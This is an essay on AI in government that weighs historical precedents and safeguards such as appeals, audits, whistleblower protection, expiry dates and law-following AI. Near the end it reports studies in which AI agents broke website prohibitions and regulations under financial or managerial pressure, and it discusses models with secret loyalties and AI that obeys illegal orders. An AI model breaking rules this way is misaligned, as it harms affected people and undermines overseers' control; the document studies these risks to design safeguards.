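In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, advised that before relying on an analogy, officials should separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They should then write down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs.

One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier at an American army camp died of the disease and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. A list of differences between 1976 and 1918 would have included the virus's failure to spread beyond one camp and the availability of antibiotics for the pneumonia that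 often follows flu. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would make officials change their minds, a question Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, had raised at the time.

Applied to AI, the method gives a list like this:

| Precedent | Likeness to AI | Main difference | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agencies | Outsiders can't see how officials use it | AI can read every message with few staff | Stronger: fewer people could object or leak |
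| Captured media | A few owners influence what millions learn | Each user gets a private answer | Stronger: people would find slant harder to notice |
| Automated benefits | An office can apply one faulty method to everyone | AI could read payslips and letters that older systems ignored | Weaker: some of the old errors are avoidable |
| Oil states | The government gets money without needing most people's work | AI could also replace officials and soldiers | Stronger: rulers would need people even less |
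| Collapsing autocracies | The ruler needs others to carry out orders | Machines might never refuse | Weaker: regimes might not fall in the same way |

The last "weaker" also makes AI look worse, because it weakens a reassuring lesson. Four of the five differences therefore make AI look more dangerous than the precedent, and a list this one-sided deserves some suspicion. Other differences would make AI look less dangerous. Most AI assistants search the web, which a bribed television channel did not do for its viewers. An oil state can sell its oil abroad, whereas an AI company might need prosperous customers at home. In the benefits case, however, another difference makes AI look more dangerous, because anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic, but an AI model's reasons may be impossible to reconstruct.

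Neustadt and May's first step also shows that some rows are less certain than others. We know that AI can read messages cheaply and that assistants answer people separately. It is unclear whether agencies will let an AI system consider a claimant's payslips. The last two rows presume that AI will do most of the work in an economy or replace an army, and it has not done either anywhere. Evidence could change the assessment in each case. For instance, the warning from Robodebt would matter less if tribunals overturned far fewer AI decisions than human ones and claimants found it just as easy to appeal.

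### Machines that never refuse

AI could dangerously break this pattern by helping autocracies last longer. All the autocracies that Geddes and her colleagues counted had human soldiers and officials, so their rates of collapse can't show how long a regime without such people would last.

80,000 Hours argues that leaders of large undertakings have had to convince their workers that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A leader with enough AI workers could proceed without convincing human ones. But the Manhattan Project fits this argument poorly, because most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. A large workforce restrains a leader only if its members understand what they are doing and can refuse. Soldiers facing a crowd usually understand,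 so replacing them with AI would remove a stronger check than replacing clerks who each see a small part of a scheme.

Complete obedience might also change how rulers behave. 80,000 Hours notes that autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to torture dissidents or ban criticism. But it doesn't find this very reassuring, because spite and fanaticism would remain. The Khmer Rouge's record gives some support to both points. Its leaders killed thousands of their own officials on suspicion of treason, which a secure regime might not have done. They also killed members of ethnic and religious minorities who posed no threat to them.

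### Machines that keep records and obey the law

AI could also break the pattern in the public's favour. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed building AI agents that refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. Before a model is deployed, engineers can put it through thousands of realistic crises to find out which orders it would obey, which no government could do with a general. Every copy of the model should then behave in much the same way.

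AI that reliably followed the law would have stopped some past abuses but not others. It would have refused to open letters for the CIA, which was a crime, or to apply Robodebt's averaging, which was unlawful from the start. But it would have enforced the Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits, which the courts upheld for years, and it would have carried out Orbán's changes to the courts and probably Hitler's decrees after the Enabling Act. Law-following AI would therefore be most useful against officials who break the law in secret. It would offer little protection from a government with the votes to rewrite the law, unless its designers told it to treat certain laws, which someone would have to choose, as beyond a majority's power to change.

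Complete records could help in some cases where obedience to the law would not. Inquiries have often had to reconstruct who knew what from memories and surviving memos. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had most of the files destroyed on MKUltra, a programme in which the agency had given people drugs without their knowledge. The Church Committee had to investigate largely without them two years later. An AI system's log would make it much harder for an official to claim that he had never seen a warning. But a ruler could also use the log to find out which of his officials had hesitated, and an agency that controlled the only copy could delete it faster than Helms's staff could destroy paper files.

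## Which safeguards does the record support for AI in government?

Elected governments sometimes hand power to people whom voters cannot remove, and the results have not always been bad. The best-known example is the independent central bank. Its officials set interest rates, which affect mortgages, savings and jobs, and politicians usually cannot overrule them or dismiss them for raising rates before an election. The conditions under which this works may help governments decide what power they can safely give to an AI system.

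### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Suppose unions and employers agree on a 3 per cent pay rise because the government has promised to keep inflation at 2 per cent. The government now has a reason to break its promise. If it cuts interest rates and prices rise by 6 per cent, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and ministers enter the election with unemployment falling. But the following year the unions expect 6 per cent inflation and ask for a 7 per cent rise, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. People are more likely to believe a promise from central bankers who don't face elections.

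Most studies link central bank independence to lower inflation, but economists dispute how much of the fall in inflation it explains. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, rated the legal independence of central banks in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of banks to the most independent quarter would eventually lower yearly inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in a rich country and 10.3 in a developing one.

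However, governments often make central banks independent after years of high inflation, which might have fallen anyway, or because international lenders demand it along with other reforms. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020) tried to account for such influences in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* and found no strong support for the claim that long independence necessarily lowers inflation. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, an analysis of 59 earlier studies, did find a link in rich countries, but the result varied with the measure of independence and the years studied.

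An institution can also be independent in law but not in practice. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque find in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* that reforms have the strongest effect in democracies and that large ones take about ten years to work fully. They add that governments in many countries have dismissed governors before their terms ended. President Erdoğan removed three governors of Turkey's central bank between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower interest rates, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in 2022.

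### Tucker's conditions for giving power away

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks low inflation alone cannot justify giving unelected central bankers this much power. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he complains that defenders of that power argue almost entirely in economic terms. He also rejects expertise as a justification, pointing out in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Officials insulated from politics can add a believable commitment to a goal the public already shares, because their professional reputations depend on achieving it.

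In his slides for *Unelected Power* (2023), Tucker argues that a task should be delegated only if it passes three tests: the public has broadly settled what it wants, the government has trouble keeping its own promises, and the task doesn't involve big choices about who gains and who loses. He names tax and social security as areas that fail the last test. If a task passes, the legislature should debate and set a clear goal that people can monitor. It should also limit the agency's powers, require the agency to publish the principles and reasons behind its decisions, and keep the ability to take those powers back. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, adds that politicians should plan how to monitor the agency and object publicly when it fails.

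Britain's arrangement comes close to this. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can take over in an extreme emergency, but only for a limited time and with Parliament's approval. Parliament can also repeal the arrangement.

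A government AI system could meet some of these conditions. "Pay people what the law entitles them to" is a clear goal that outsiders can check. "Reduce fraud" is a poor goal, because a system could appear to achieve it by frightening honest people out of applying. Engineers can also restrict what a system can do more tightly than any statute restricts an official, for example by giving it no access to bank accounts.

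Other conditions are harder to meet. A model can write a reason for every decision, but the text may not describe how it reached the decision. It has no career or reputation to lose, although its supplier does. It is also hard to separate applying a rule from choosing who loses. Robodebt's officials did not change benefit levels, but they took money from people with irregular work by accepting averaged income as evidence. An AI system's commitment to a goal may be easier to break than a central bank's. Erdoğan had to dismiss his central bank governors in public, whereas a minister who controls a model's instructions could change them overnight without anyone outside noticing.

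### An appeal that can reverse the decision

Many people who appealed against Robodebt won, but the tribunal's rulings did not help anyone else. An effective appeal system must therefore require the agency to stop using a method that keeps losing on appeal. It also needs reviewers who have the power to reverse a decision, the claimant's file and enough time to read it.

Human review often fails because the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues of people using automated aids in flying tasks. Participants followed recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked their other instruments less when they had the aid. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants judged defendants awaiting trial.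 Those shown an algorithm's risk score anchored on it, and in some conditions seeing the score widened the racial gap in their decisions.

Reviewers may also step in at the wrong moments. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Heavy caseloads make this worse, since an official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

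But people don't always defer to machines. The child-protection workers in Colorado often departed from the algorithm's score, and their decisions improved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, changed their answers less often than members of the public did after seeing advice. Their training may be the reason, though the study could not test this. The paper also cites research suggesting that the best remedies make people verify the machine's answer independently. An agency could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. It could also slip known errors into the queue and publish how many the reviewers caught.

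People affected by a decision also need a chance to understand and question it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that attention to the official's judgement can hide whether they have that chance. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* recommends that an identifiable official review life-altering decisions and record the reasons, and that agencies publish lists of their AI systems with instructions for appealing. It also recounts a failed challenge in Wisconsin to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The state's supreme court let judges keep using the scores even though it acknowledged that their basis was opaque.

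### Independent audit

Appeals depend on victims who notice a mistake and have the energy to fight it, but an auditor can look for mistakes that nobody has reported. An auditor with a legal right to Fujitsu's transaction data could have found the bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system years before the postmasters could afford to sue.

There is good evidence that audits change officials' behaviour. The economist Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, and arranged for the government to tell some of them that their chance of being audited had risen from the usual 4 per cent to 100 per cent. This reduced the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points. In Brazil, the government chose which towns to audit by lottery. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters there were less likely to re-elect mayors whose corruption the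 auditors exposed before an election, especially where local radio could report it.

Auditors can examine software too. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that six failed its basic requirements. The court could check them because it is independent of the ministries and has a legal right to their records.

New York City's hiring law shows how an audit requirement can become a formality. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. Audits can also mislead when the organisation under review chooses and pays the auditor, or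 decides which records to hand over.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Auditors often need an insider to tell them where to look. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer on Robodebt, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The scheme continued for more than two years afterward. Her warning might have mattered much more if she could have safely taken her evidence to someone with the power to stop the scheme.

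Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where people who report false claims on the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Most of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or suffered in other ways. The government gained from these disclosures because they concerned companies, but it has less reason to reward someone who exposes its own misconduct.

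Whistleblower laws can also fail to protect the steps needed to make a disclosure. Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official, complained internally in 2017 about harsh debt collection and later spoke to journalists. Prosecutors charged him over how he had gathered his evidence, and the courts held that the law protected a disclosure but not the preparation for it. He pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, although the judge recorded no conviction.

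Automation also leaves fewer employees to notice wrongdoing, so an agency that replaces most of its staff would need to keep some people who can read the system's logs and report directly to an auditor or a parliamentary committee. Otherwise the only witnesses might be a few engineers the minister chose.

### Competing suppliers

The Post Office was still using Horizon 25 years after introducing it. A government that can switch suppliers is less likely to defend a faulty system for lack of an alternative. Having several suppliers would also make secret loyalties harder to exploit, since a conspirator would have to corrupt more than one company's AI models. Similarly, in Besley and Prat's model, bribing the news media is harder when there are more outlets.

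Competition among suppliers gives less protection against the government itself. If one supplier refuses to help with surveillance, a minister can turn to another, as the Department of War could when Anthropic kept its limits. Each extra supplier therefore makes any one company's refusal less effective.

There may also be less choice than there appears to be, because several contractors can resell the same underlying model, and even different models often fail on the same cases. Suppose two systems each make mistakes in 5 per cent of cases. If the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases, so using one to check the other would catch nearly all errors. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases, ten times as many. In a large comparison of language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when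 two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Competition might not last either. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that leading companies may increasingly keep their best systems for their own research instead of selling them. This safeguard has the weakest evidence of the five, because no government has yet run important services on several interchangeable AI systems.

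### Expiry dates

When a power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need a majority to remove it. This helped to end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so members of Congress could block the programme by doing nothing. The section lapsed for a day before Congress passed a replacement that banned bulk collection.

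Yet Congress had renewed the same section in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know how the NSA was using it. An expiry date works only if legislators know what they are renewing. Otherwise they tend to renew out of habit, or because no one wants to be blamed for the next attack. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act as a temporary measure in 1974, within days of bombings in Birmingham. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001.

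For AI, the legislature could require an independent audit some months before each renewal, so that members have its findings when they decide. It would also need to make refusing renewal practical by ensuring that the agency still has an older procedure to return to. Requiring the agency to handle a small share of cases by hand would maintain caseworkers' skills and give auditors decisions to compare with the automated ones. This would cost money every year, which makes it an obvious target for the next budget cuts.

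### Law-following AI

All five safeguards rely on people outside the system, or on staff willing to act against their superiors. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building some of the restraint into the AI. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that lack this limit "AI henchmen".

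They argue that government would need this more than business would, partly because the threat of prison or a claim for damages restrains officials but not AI agents. They imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for insolence, the warden forges a doctor's note, and the pharmacy stops the medicine. Under American law the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the statute covers only "persons", the medical staff did not know the note was false, and the state itself may be immune.

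O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from sensitive government posts until tests show that they reliably follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that the tests must cover cases where someone orders the agent to break the law. Courts could also cancel decisions made by agents that had not passed the tests. At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, scholars disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI. Few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter human officials, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

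Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the framework's main legal innovation is to give AI agents duties without making them legal persons. Albania's Constitutional Court took a different approach to Diella, leaving every duty with the body or official that holds the power. A government could do both, as long as ministers could never use an AI agent's duties as an excuse for failing in their own.

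Current agents fall far short of this standard. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested agents on collecting data from websites that prohibited automated collection. Given neutral instructions, the agents obeyed the prohibition less than 5 per cent of the time. Ignoring a website's terms is much less serious than withholding medicine, so this result is weak evidence of how the same agents would treat a prisoner. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes a test closer to the problem in government. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company, and all twelve often broke regulations when there was a financial incentive or pressure from a manager to do so. Including the rule in a model's instructions was not enough to prevent this. Stating the penalty could increase violations, because the models weighed the fine against the gain.

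### Who decides what the law means?

A law-following agent has to decide what the law requires, often before any court has ruled. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach an odd conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide, which leaves the final authority with human judges. The agent would have to ignore some ways of escaping liability, such as bribing a judge or expecting a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind a government never reach a court. A secret court can also get the law wrong, and an agent that correctly predicted the surveillance court's rulings would have gone on collecting telephone records.

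In the United States, the president can set interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. In 2002 those lawyers advised that the CIA could lawfully use interrogation methods such as waterboarding, and the department withdrew a central memo two years later. An AI agent that deferred to the lawyers would have helped with the interrogations, while one that did not would have overruled an elected president's officials based on its own training. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require agents not to defer.

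Human officials read the law differently, so a bad interpretation seldom controls all of them at once. A single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over how these agents interpret the law first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Workshop participants raised further design choices, including whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. They also warned that agents that never overlook a breach could make rarely enforced rules much harsher than legislators intended.

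These problems matter less when the violation is obvious. No serious reading of American law allows a warden to forge a medical note. One safeguard would be a short list of clear prohibitions against acts such as falsifying evidence, hiding records from a court or firing on peaceful crowds. The list would leave out many abuses, but it would give whoever interprets the law less room to bend it. It would also be closer to what people expect of a decent official than a duty to settle every doubtful legal question.

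### The rules in late 2026

Few current rules provide these safeguards, and some of those that do have not taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | Companies and most public bodies | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Developers and users, including public bodies | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
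| Australia's new review tribunal | Federal agencies whose decisions it reviews | In force since October 2024 |
| Illinois's audit law | AI developers | Enacted |
| White House accord | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Voluntary |

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. An office might try to avoid this requirement by having someone click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that loophole, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

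The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that help decide who receives public benefits. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and public bodies must assign competent staff to oversee them. The Act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

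Australia's reforms address Robodebt's failures more directly. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old appeals tribunal in 2024, has a panel for cases that raise wider issues, and other members must take its guidance decisions into account. This makes it harder for an agency to keep using a method after repeatedly losing the same argument, although it can still refuse to change until someone takes it to court. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted the idea in 2023 but was still consulting on the framework a year later.

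American measures focus on AI companies. Illinois's audit law applies to AI developers, so it does not let an auditor examine how a state agency uses their models. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce the accord, and it covers only the companies' conduct. An auditor under such an agreement might find a secret loyalty in a model, but would have no authority over a president who openly ordered agencies to use that model against his opponents.

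Even the stronger European law, the AI Act, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armies and secret agencies can therefore use such systems without following the Act's rules on oversight and explanation, even though abuses in these institutions are the hardest for outsiders to see and an official's refusal has sometimes mattered most there.
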